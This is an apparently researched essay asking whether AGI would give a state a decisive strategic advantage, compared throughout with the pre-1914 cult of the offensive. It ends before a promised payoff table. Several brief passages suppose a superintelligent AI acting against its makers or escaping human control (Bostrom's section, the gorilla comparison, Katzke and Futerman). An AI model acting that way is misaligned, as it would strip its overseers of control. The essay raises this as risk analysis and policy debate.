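# Does AGI bring a decisive strategic advantage? The belief compared with the pre-1914 cult of the offensive

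## The claim that the first state with AGI could dominate the rest

Some writers and officials hold that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the rest. Before 1914, many European soldiers and statesmen believed that attackers held the advantage and that wars would be short, although the weapons of the day favoured defenders. Scholars call that belief the cult of the offensive, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera counts it among the main causes of the First World War. Comparing the two beliefs is one way to test the claim about AGI, which may be right even though the earlier belief was wrong.

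### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. In the best-known arguments, the power to dominate the world comes from superintelligence, and AGI is the step that leads to it.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any existing or future attack. By that standard, a state that could annihilate its rival but not survive the retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

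A first-mover advantage is the gain from acting before a rival. Building AGI first and striking first are separate cases, and a state can have good reason to build first without any reason to strike first. But a state that expects to lose the race to build AGI and never catch up has a motive to attack while it still can.

### Bostrom: the lead and the length of takeoff

Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. His answer depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and above all on how long it takes. He expressed its speed as a ratio:

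rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of the effort, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. In one of his examples, a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while humans do the work. Once the system contributes as much as they do, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months capacity has grown more than a thousandfold. He offered the figures only to show the mechanism. He thought a takeoff of years or less more likely than one of decades, but conceded that nobody knew how recalcitrance behaves near the human level.

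He then compared the length of a takeoff with the leads that states have held. In six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, the leader was ahead of the next country by between about one month (human spaceflight) and about 60 months (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads). A takeoff of hours or days is shorter than any of these leads, so the leader would almost certainly finish alone. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it lasted months or years, either outcome would be possible.

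In his worked example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. Both projects have to go through the nine slow months, so the leader's advantage depends on whether its six-month lead is longer than the fast final stretch of three months. If that stretch took two years, the same lead would give a much smaller advantage.

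Bostrom acknowledged that imitation can shrink a lead. But he added that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, and that a strong enough leader might stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

Bostrom also did not assume that a winner would use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom listed what restrains human organisations: aversion to risk, uncertainty, fear of being overthrown by insiders, and the resources conquest requires. He thought a large enough technological lead would reduce those resources, making a power with superintelligence more likely to set up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

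Bostrom was analysing a possibility, not urging states to race. He wrote about a "project", which might belong to a company, a state or a group of states. He also thought the most immediate power would lie with the machine, which might act against its makers. He advised collaboration, starting while nobody yet knows who would win, on the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

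### Aschenbrenner: from automated research to a lead of months

A decade later, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) forecast what had been raised as a possibility and proposed a policy in response. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series alongside the launch of an AGI investment fund, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher.

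The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* starts from that point. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips then available could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. The efficiency of AI algorithms had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or threefold, a year. He expected the automated researchers to fit a decade of such progress, a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less. He considered this tenfold acceleration conservative, given roughly a million times more research effort.

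Automated researchers would need chips for experiments and would have no more of them than human researchers, which Aschenbrenner calls the most important bottleneck. But he argues that they could test ideas at small scale, avoid bugs and choose experiments better, and so get ten times as much from the same hardware. His friend James Bradbury objects that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and add little to progress at the leading laboratories, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them worked on the wrong problems and did not know the laboratories' methods.

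Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that ideas get harder to find. He estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, so each round of progress should supply more than enough research effort for the next. This estimate omits the laboratories' computing power, which also grew fast in those years, so it probably overstates what extra researchers could do without more computing power. Aschenbrenner accepts that the transition to superintelligence might take a few years.

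*The Free World Must Prevail* extends his argument to war. He argues that billions of automated scientists would develop weapons and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided victory.

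Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War supports his claim less than he suggests. The coalition went to war with weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn such designs into millions of interceptors and billions of drones, but he concedes that robotics might cause a few years of delay. A rival only months behind could use those years to catch up, unless the leader's AI had by then become too advanced to match.

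Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These are conjectures, and he does not estimate how many warheads would survive such an attack. A few might be enough to deter it.

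His best-known conclusion is that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He says this depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from human-level to substantially superhuman in months. The conclusion also relies on tools that need little manufacturing: hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. Elsewhere in the chapter, he refers to a lead of a couple of years.

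He therefore concludes that the United States and its allies must win, preferably by about two years, so that they have time to slow down for safety. Once their victory was clear, they would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted limits on the spread of the technology. He calls hopes for a safety treaty before then "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break out of it.

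### Four links in the claim

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call Aschenbrenner's reasoning the "dominance doctrine" and find versions of it in the writings of others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The doctrine is easier to test if it is divided into four parts.

| Link | Bostrom | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
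| AGI yields a large jump in capability | Defends it, but does not exclude a slow takeoff | Defends it at length and answers objections |
| The jump becomes usable military power | Mostly assumes it; sketches how an AI might seize power | Defends it by analogy and with a list of future weapons; assumes fast production |
| Rivals cannot copy or counter it in time | Defends it for short takeoffs; says less about attacks on the leader | Denies it under the security of 2024; makes it a goal of policy |
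| The winner can turn it into lasting political control | Treats it as an open question and judges it fairly likely | Argues that a dictator could entrench his rule; assumes that a democratic winner could impose a stable settlement |

The claim is true only if all four are. If each were, for illustration, 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 24 per cent.

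Much depends on how fast AI capabilities jump. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He was thinking of a small project, which would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. A great power starts with an army and a large share of the world's output, so it needs a smaller jump than a company does.

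Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could easily steal American algorithms or the trained models themselves, and that someone could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. By his own account, then, being first would not be enough, because the leader would also have to keep its secrets. He also expects every state that is behind to feel a strong incentive to disable the leading state's computing clusters before the leader pulls away. Bostrom likewise notes that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project that it could not acquire. Neither writer shows that such an attack would fail.

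Of the steps in the argument, lasting control has the least support. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to secure the governments it wanted. Advocates can reply that superintelligence would open a much wider gap. Aschenbrenner cites the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Participants in KatjaGrace's discussion pointed out that disease and local allies contributed much to those conquests, though one of them answered that an AI could recruit allies too. Before it can dominate other states, the winner must also be able to control its own AI, a condition Amadori and colleagues identify as central to the doctrine. Aschenbrenner calls this problem unsolved but solvable, but if he is wrong that it can be solved, no state wins.

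### Warranted, motivated or self-fulfilling

A belief of this kind, in 1914 or now, is warranted if the available evidence and arguments support it. For AGI, they must support all four links. The belief is motivated if people hold or promote it partly because it serves their interests. Faith in the attack might serve an army, and fear of losing an AI race might serve a company that wants funds or light regulation. Such a motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, particularly evidence from people who stand to gain, but it does not make the belief false.

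A belief is self-fulfilling if it leads people to act in ways that bring about what it predicts. One way the belief in a decisive advantage from AGI may do this is by creating the race and hostility it assumes. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, and Mateusz argues that this programme might provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to answer. Both countries could then race for years and end in an armed stand-off, with neither holding a decisive advantage.

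Alternatively, the belief may help create the advantage. A government convinced that the first AGI will decide everything may spend heavily on its laboratories, guard their secrets and deny chips to its rivals. This could widen a lead that rivals would otherwise have closed by imitation. But the technology limits how far this can work. If sensors cannot detect a submarine, for example, a government's conviction will not help find it. The belief can also lead to conflict without creating an advantage. Before 1914, faith in the offensive helped cause a war, but it did not make the attacks succeed.

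## The historical case: faith in the attack before 1914

### What European leaders believed

By 1914, repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had made it much harder to attack a prepared position, and railways let a defender rush troops to a threatened front. Yet according to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, said in 1912 that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Émile Driant, a French deputy, said that the first great battle would decide the whole war. In August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II told departing German troops that they would be home before the leaves fell.

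The belief extended to politics. Many Germans expected other states to join the stronger side, or give way to it, rather than combine against it. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the German chief of staff, hoped Belgium would come to terms. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, forecast that Britain would stay neutral. Belgium resisted, and Britain entered the war on 4 August.

Leaders could have learned otherwise from four recent wars: the American Civil War, Russia's war against Turkey in 1877–78, the Boer War in South Africa and Japan's war against Russia in 1904–05. Van Evera argues that all four showed how much new weapons had strengthened defenders. Jack Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, points to entrenchment and accurate fire in the last two. He argues that this defensive advantage should have made Europe very stable, but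 that offensive doctrines made every state fear invasion. Some British and French officers answered the evidence by arguing that attacking raised soldiers' morale, and that morale would overcome firepower.

### Foch's sum

Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, thought he could prove by arithmetic that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, which Foch counted as an advantage for the attack. If every man fires ten times a minute, the advantage grows to 10,000 bullets.

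But the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders at either rate, so faster fire has not improved their relative position. Foch also counted bullets fired instead of men hit, and a man crossing open ground is far easier to hit than a man in a trench. Suppose that 1 per cent of the defenders' bullets hit an exposed attacker, 0.1 per cent of the attackers' bullets hit an entrenched defender, and the crossing takes five minutes. These figures are invented for illustration, and in the table both sides keep firing at full strength even as their men fall.

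| Shots per man per minute | Foch's "balance" per minute | Attackers hit in five minutes | Defenders hit in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 × 5 × 1% = 50 | 2,000 × 1 × 5 × 0.1% = 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 × 10 × 5 × 1% = 500 | 2,000 × 10 × 5 × 0.1% = 100 |

The attackers lose 40 more men than the defenders at the slow rate and 400 more at the fast one. At the fast rate, 1,500 attackers would still reach the trench and might take it. At 40 shots a minute, however, by the same calculation, the defenders would hit all 2,000 attackers. Foch also assumed that soldiers could shoot at the full rate while advancing.

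### Five dangers and the crisis of July 1914

Van Evera took five dangers that arise when attacking is easy from international relations theory, especially Robert Jervis's work. He argued that a mistaken belief that attacking is easy produces the same dangers. When a small advantage in troops is enough to conquer a lot of territory, every shift in the balance of forces becomes more alarming and more tempting.

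The first danger is a more aggressive foreign policy. German leaders thought a larger empire was necessary for their security and within reach. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Russian leaders feared that if Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, German power would soon reach Constantinople and threaten southern Russia. States that feel so exposed also cling to their allies. France and Britain hesitated to restrain Russia in July 1914 partly because they feared losing it as an ally.

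Another danger is preemption, in which a state moves first because either side would gain by doing so. Russia began preliminary measures on 25–26 July, announced a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary for 29 July, and ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. Sergei Sazonov, its foreign minister, hoped to mobilise in secret, but the German ambassador came to his ministry with one of the red call-up posters. France began its own preparations on 25 July. Joffre warned the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

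These preparations were especially dangerous because the German plan called for an invasion almost as soon as Germany mobilised. To reach France, the German army needed the railway junction at Liège, in Belgium, and had to seize it before the Belgians could prepare to defend it.

Van Evera calculates that states detected most of each other's secret military measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days, so a head start gained a state about two to four days at most. He concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure". He also admits direct evidence of motives is scarce, and infers faith in the attack partly from the leaders' haste. But leaders who understood the strength of the defence could also have hurried, because ground lost in the first weeks would be hard to win back. The German army, for example, held most of Belgium and part of northern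 France for four years.

Windows give states a motive for preventive war, which is war started now to avoid a harder fight later. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, and German officials expected Russian power to grow rapidly until 1917. By Jagow's later account, Moltke urged him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. Bethmann Hollweg conceded during the war that it had been preventive "in a certain sense". Germany had helped to create this window, because its army expansion after 1912 provoked the larger Russian and French expansions that now alarmed it.

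In a 2014 article described in SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, Snyder argues that all the great powers, not just Germany, thought the moment favourable. He explains this by their anxieties about allies and their domestic politics. If two enemies both expect the balance of power to move against them, at least one is wrong.

The fourth danger is brinkmanship, including the fait accompli, an action completed before others can stop it. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Austria-Hungary and Germany hoped to defeat Serbia before the Entente powers (France, Russia and Britain) could intervene. Their speed also left the Entente little time to warn Germany that attacking Serbia would lead to a larger war.

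Secrecy, the last of the five, made the others worse. German planners hid the Liège operation from Bethmann Hollweg and possibly the Kaiser. British leaders did not know that German mobilisation meant immediate war, so they did not see how urgent it was to stop Russia from mobilising.

Van Evera then asks what would have happened if Europe's leaders had understood the strength of the defence. Germany could have let Russia's build-up continue, confident that it could hold off an invasion. States could have waited longer before mobilising, and their armies might have manned their own trenches instead of crossing frontiers. Britain could more easily have warned Germany and restrained Russia. He concludes that Europe would in all likelihood soon have forgotten the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

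### What the belief brought about

Believers in the attack thought that rivals were likely to attack and that attacks would succeed. The first belief was partly self-fulfilling. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, explained that Russia mobilised against Germany because it expected Germany to strike before the Russian armaments programme was complete. German leaders then treated Russian mobilisation as a reason to strike. This spiral is only a partial explanation, since Van Evera notes that Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of the partial mobilisation, before it knew of the full one.

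The second prediction was wrong. The offensive plans of Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all failed in 1914, as The National Interest's *The Great War* recounts. Van Evera thinks the German plan nearly succeeded only because the French army attacked in Alsace-Lorraine when it should have stayed on the defensive. Belief in the offensive had changed what governments did, but advancing infantry were still vulnerable to machine guns.

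### Whose interests the belief served

Snyder (1989), in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, attributes the doctrines of 1914 partly to the interests of armies as organisations. He argues that these interests may shape an army's doctrine more than the weapons of the day do. This would explain why generals in several countries concluded that attack had the advantage, even though the wars they studied suggested that defence did.

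Civilians also had something to gain. Van Evera notes that members of the German elite used security arguments partly to strengthen their social and political position at home, while military spokesmen exaggerated both the threat to Germany and the benefits of empire. In 1910 Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who was about to take charge of German foreign policy, admitted that neither France nor Britain wanted war and that nobody would start one unless Germany did.

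But the public took the warnings seriously. Bethmann Hollweg complained as early as 1909 that the Pan-Germans, a nationalist movement, were making a reasonable foreign policy impossible. Admiral Georg von Müller later blamed Germany's conduct in July 1914 partly on public pressure stirred up by nationalists. A government may therefore find it hard to abandon a claim that its supporters first made for convenience.

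Motive alone does not show that German fears about a rearmed Russia were baseless. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis answers that these fears do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations, though better policies might have dealt with them.

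### Did German leaders expect a short war?

The most serious challenge to Van Evera's account is *The New History of World War I* (2007), by the political scientist Keir Lieber. Lieber argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He holds that they did not misjudge modern warfare or attack for fear that their enemies would move first.

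Much of his evidence comes from research by the historian Stig Förster, according to a 2021 summary of *The New History of World War I*. Moltke the Elder, who had led the Prussian army to its quick victory over France in 1870–71, thought it very unlikely that any country could repeat it. His successors shared many of his fears, and internal documents show that senior officers expected a war of attrition if Germany did not win quickly. In 1914 Germany left the Netherlands alone, partly to keep a neutral neighbour through which it could trade, a precaution that makes little sense for a war of a few weeks. Some of the officers who best understood how long the war might last were also among the keenest to fight it.

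Lieber also uses the work of Terence Zuber, a military historian who disputes that the Schlieffen Plan was a real campaign plan. In the usual account, Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the general staff, set out in this 1905 document how Germany would defeat France before turning on Russia. Zuber argues that Schlieffen wrote it to win funding for a larger army. The plan used units that did not exist even in 1914, and Schlieffen never tested it in a war game. Critics reply that it still reflected aims found in other German plans. If Zuber is right, the document is poor evidence that the general staff expected a quick victory, because it shows that an army may describe a war in a way that helps it win funding.

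Internal documents are better evidence of what generals thought than speeches to departing troops. Van Evera also relies on Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired general. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Bernhardi's views did not represent those of the German military leadership, whose members were increasingly fatalistic about a war they considered inevitable. Lieber's objection therefore weakens the claim that the general staff was confident of a short war, but it has less bearing on what French generals or the German public believed.

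People who feared a long war could still plan to attack, because, as The National Interest points out, the only way to keep the war short was to win it quickly, which required an offensive. Van Evera had noticed that some officers accepted that defenders had the advantage on the battlefield but still thought the attacker had it in the war as a whole. He also argued that his conclusion did not depend on how aggressive German aims were. If Germany wanted to dominate Europe, faith in the attack made that aim look attainable. If it did not, the same faith explains the hasty mobilisations.

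Even with this answer, only part of his case holds. If German leaders expected years of slaughter and wanted war anyway, a better understanding of machine guns would not have done much to stop them, and his peaceful alternative becomes less likely. Snyder replied to Lieber, and the two continued the argument in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

Scott Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, raises a different objection. He agrees that the war plans of 1914 relied on rapid offensives that left no time for diplomacy, but he attributes them to the need to help allies. If France had merely defended its frontier, Germany could have sent most of its army against Russia. Van Evera's argument suggests that an ally able to defend itself needs less help. That is truer of Russia than of a small state such as Serbia, which its enemies overran in 1915. So a state with weak allies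 may reasonably plan to attack, even when defenders generally have the advantage.

Historians still disagree about the role of fear of decline. In *New Light on 1914?*, Marc Trachtenberg argues that Russian and French leaders thought in terms of preventive war just as German leaders did. Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. Fear of decline matters for the comparison with AGI because a government need not expect an easy victory to start a war, and believing that waiting would be worse may be enough.

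### Races against rivals who were not racing

The rival powers were arming against one another before 1914, but twice in the following half-century Americans raced against an opponent who was doing much less than they feared.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to support atomic research. Many of the scientists who later worked on the American bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme, because it would have taken too long to affect the war and would have used materials and workers needed elsewhere. The American project continued, and in its peak year used about 0.4 per cent of national output.

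The second case followed the Soviet Union's first successful test of an intercontinental missile, in August 1957. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly sooner. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories produced missiles "like sausages". In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, wrote that the figure virtually demolished the premise of his work. By then the United States had built up its own missile force to close the supposed gap.

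Unlike the offensives of 1914, the atomic bomb worked. The United States gained a four-year monopoly, even though Germany had not been competing for it. Governments also sometimes underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb, but it built one four years after the war. Both cases show the value of finding out what a rival is actually doing, and of continuing to check after a programme has begun.

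### What carries over to AGI

Writing about China and the United States often draws comparisons with 1914, usually likening China to imperial Germany. Chong and Hall, in *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today*, think this comparison hides too many differences. Germany, for example, lay between two hostile powers and planned for a war on two fronts. They recommend looking instead at specific strains that helped cause the war. Van Evera's five dangers can be used in this way, and each has a possible counterpart in a race to build AGI.

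| Danger in Van Evera's account | Possible counterpart for AGI |
|---|---|
| Aggressive policy | A state tries to seize or control chip factories, energy or minerals because it thinks that losing the race would be fatal |
| Preemption | Each side prepares to sabotage the other's data centres, and attacks early for fear of losing its own |
| Wider windows | A state that is falling behind attacks before its rival builds superintelligence, or the leader uses its advantage before it fades |
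| Brinkmanship and faits accomplis | A government puts a powerful new system into military service before other states can object or negotiate limits |
| Secrecy | States hide training runs and capabilities, so rivals have to guess and may assume the worst |

The shorter the lead that governments believe to be decisive, the more serious these dangers become. Joffre counted that lead in days, while Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of months could settle everything. Months would allow more time for diplomacy than there was in July 1914, but much less than arms control usually takes.

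The comparison is limited because AGI, unlike the weapons of 1914, has no combat record. Before the war, officers could study what entrenched riflemen had done to attackers in South Africa and Manchuria, and those who kept their faith in the attack did so against that evidence. People who expect AGI to be decisive are not ignoring evidence of that kind, because none exists. Calling their belief a cult because of what happened in 1914 would therefore assume that the belief is wrong, which has not been shown.

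The comparison is also limited because building AGI first, unlike striking first, is not an attack. Mobilisation in 1914 was not itself an attack either. It led to war because Germany's plan required an immediate invasion and its leaders thought it was too risky to wait. A race to AGI would become similarly dangerous if a government decided that it must use force once a rival's project reached a certain point, especially if it kept that decision secret.

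## Arguments and models: would the advantage be decisive, and does believing so cause a race?

AGI has no combat record, so anyone testing the claim that it would bring a decisive advantage must reason from past wars, earlier technologies and models. The claim has four links: a large jump in capability, usable military power, a lead that rivals cannot close, and lasting control. Several critics grant the first for the sake of argument and dispute the other three.

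### What a cleverer and faster army could win

An army with AGI might make better decisions than its enemy and would certainly make them faster. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that neither advantage would bring easy victory over a competent opponent, and that the gains from being first are easy to overstate.

Better decisions help less than one might expect because opponents learn to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, one player tries to match the other's coin, and a player who tosses the coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, even a much cleverer one. Weisiger, a political scientist, argues that armies also vary their strategies so that no single plan is sure to beat them. Germany conquered France in 1940 through deception, but it took an enormous risk. If French and British generals had recognised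 sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky. But tossing a coin protects a player only while the rules stay the same. An army with much better weapons, or with sensors that reveal the enemy's choice, would win far more often.

Speed also has limits. In Ukraine both sides answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and Weisiger expects any weapon that gives one side a large advantage to become the other's main target. Few systems survive long when advanced armies fight, so an army using AGI could fight only as fast as its suppliers could replace its losses. AI weaker than AGI would also provide many of the benefits of speed, and a rival slightly behind would have that AI too. Weisiger adds that advanced AI could make well-supplied defensive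 positions even harder to attack. If so, a government that expected AGI to favor the attacker would repeat the mistake governments made in 1914.

Weisiger thinks cyberattacks are the area where AGI would most plausibly outperform people, but he argues that it would have no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks. Attackers have occasionally reached such computers. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, probably got in on a USB drive. But sabotaging one plant over months is much easier than disabling all of a country's forces at once.

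Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Weisiger argues that a single successful retaliatory strike could do intolerable damage, so rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming attack. If such an attack destroyed 99 per cent of a 300-warhead arsenal, three warheads would remain. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that nobody could test the attack under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, randomise its behaviour, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver warheads by other means.

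A state could still gain a great deal without overcoming nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "subnuclear dominance". New drones, or a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, might let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear forces remained intact. The paper uses "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that also neutralises those forces and leaves rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

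Even victory would not guarantee control. Weisiger argues that even well-composed propaganda cannot persuade people to act against their core interests, and that a conquered population might dismiss any friendly message as AI propaganda and resist harder. This argument is good if the winner needs people's cooperation, but weaker if the winner is prepared to rule through automated surveillance, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

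### Whether the leader could stay far enough ahead

Bostrom compared the length of a lead with the length of takeoff. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider how large the lead would have to be. They number successive levels of AI capability and observe that advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI can overpower even AI one level below. But progress may be smoother. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case building AGI first would not be decisive unless the leader kept widening its lead.

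Rivals have several ways to prevent this. They can steal the leader's model, though they would still need the skill and the chips to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Rivals can also train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Catching up will also be easier than pulling ahead if each advance is harder than the one before.

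These points are weaker if AI speeds up its own development. An intelligence explosion could take the leader through many levels of capability before rivals reacted, and AI might improve security enough to stop theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept both possibilities, but answer that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely.

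Early profits from AI could also prolong a lead by paying for chips and research that a rival could not afford. RAND has studied when such feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. It warns against overreacting to leads that will fade and against underestimating the conditions that make others last.

### Superintelligence and the lessons of past wars

Weisiger's objections draw on wars between humans, and superintelligence may not fit the pattern. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but take this possibility seriously. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon is reluctant to reason about something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that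 being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to trust any list of countermeasures completely, but it is not evidence that a particular feat, such as finding every submarine, is possible. It also should not reassure a government that wants to race, because the gorillas represent all humans, including those who built the machine. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the real question is whether humans would stay in control.

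Some of the objections survive the gorilla comparison better than others. Counter-innovation fares worst, since a defender can hardly jam a weapon it does not understand. Unpredictability helps only a side whose options are still roughly as good as its enemy's. Limits on supply hold for longer because even a superintelligence would need time to build factories, although a cyberweapon or a pathogen requires few of them. Nuclear retaliation is still a serious obstacle, because leaders ordering a disarming strike would be risking their own cities on an untested plan. Theft remains possible until the front-runner's security improves, so a rival has reason to steal early. The danger of losing control grows with the power of the system, so the more an advocate of racing relies on the gorilla comparison, the harder it is to assume that any state would win.

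AGI could also change the balance of power without giving anyone dominance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It argues that AGI would add to a state's power only if it could do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. The report identifies five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects. Growth, influence and military capabilities could strengthen the country that built AGI, but loss of control would weaken it, and political effects such as damage to social cohesion could offset its gains.

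Although CNAS denies that AGI would automatically bring dominance, it recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. It also wants officials to rehearse how and when Washington could stop a Chinese AGI project. A government that fears falling seriously behind may therefore consider theft or force even if it does not believe AGI would bring a decisive advantage.

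### What follows if states believe the advantage is decisive

The belief can affect what states do even if it is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology. A state might attack a rival's AI project because it fears a disarming strike, even if the rival could never carry one out. Weisiger likewise expects military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

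But the belief could be dangerous even if it were true. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states know this. It argues that these assumptions, which motivate racing, also make racing dangerous. A rival that expected its nuclear deterrent to fail soon might attack data centres and chip factories, gambling that a limited strike would not bring nuclear retaliation. If the rival could steal the technology instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose its lead.

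Katzke and Futerman see three ways out of this dilemma, all of them poor. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race against it. The leader might hide its project, but that is difficult when the project needs huge data centres. Or the rival might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

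A leader that avoided war would still have to control a hastily developed system able to defeat the world's armies. If the leader succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Advocates of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows one state's payoffs in each account. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters most.

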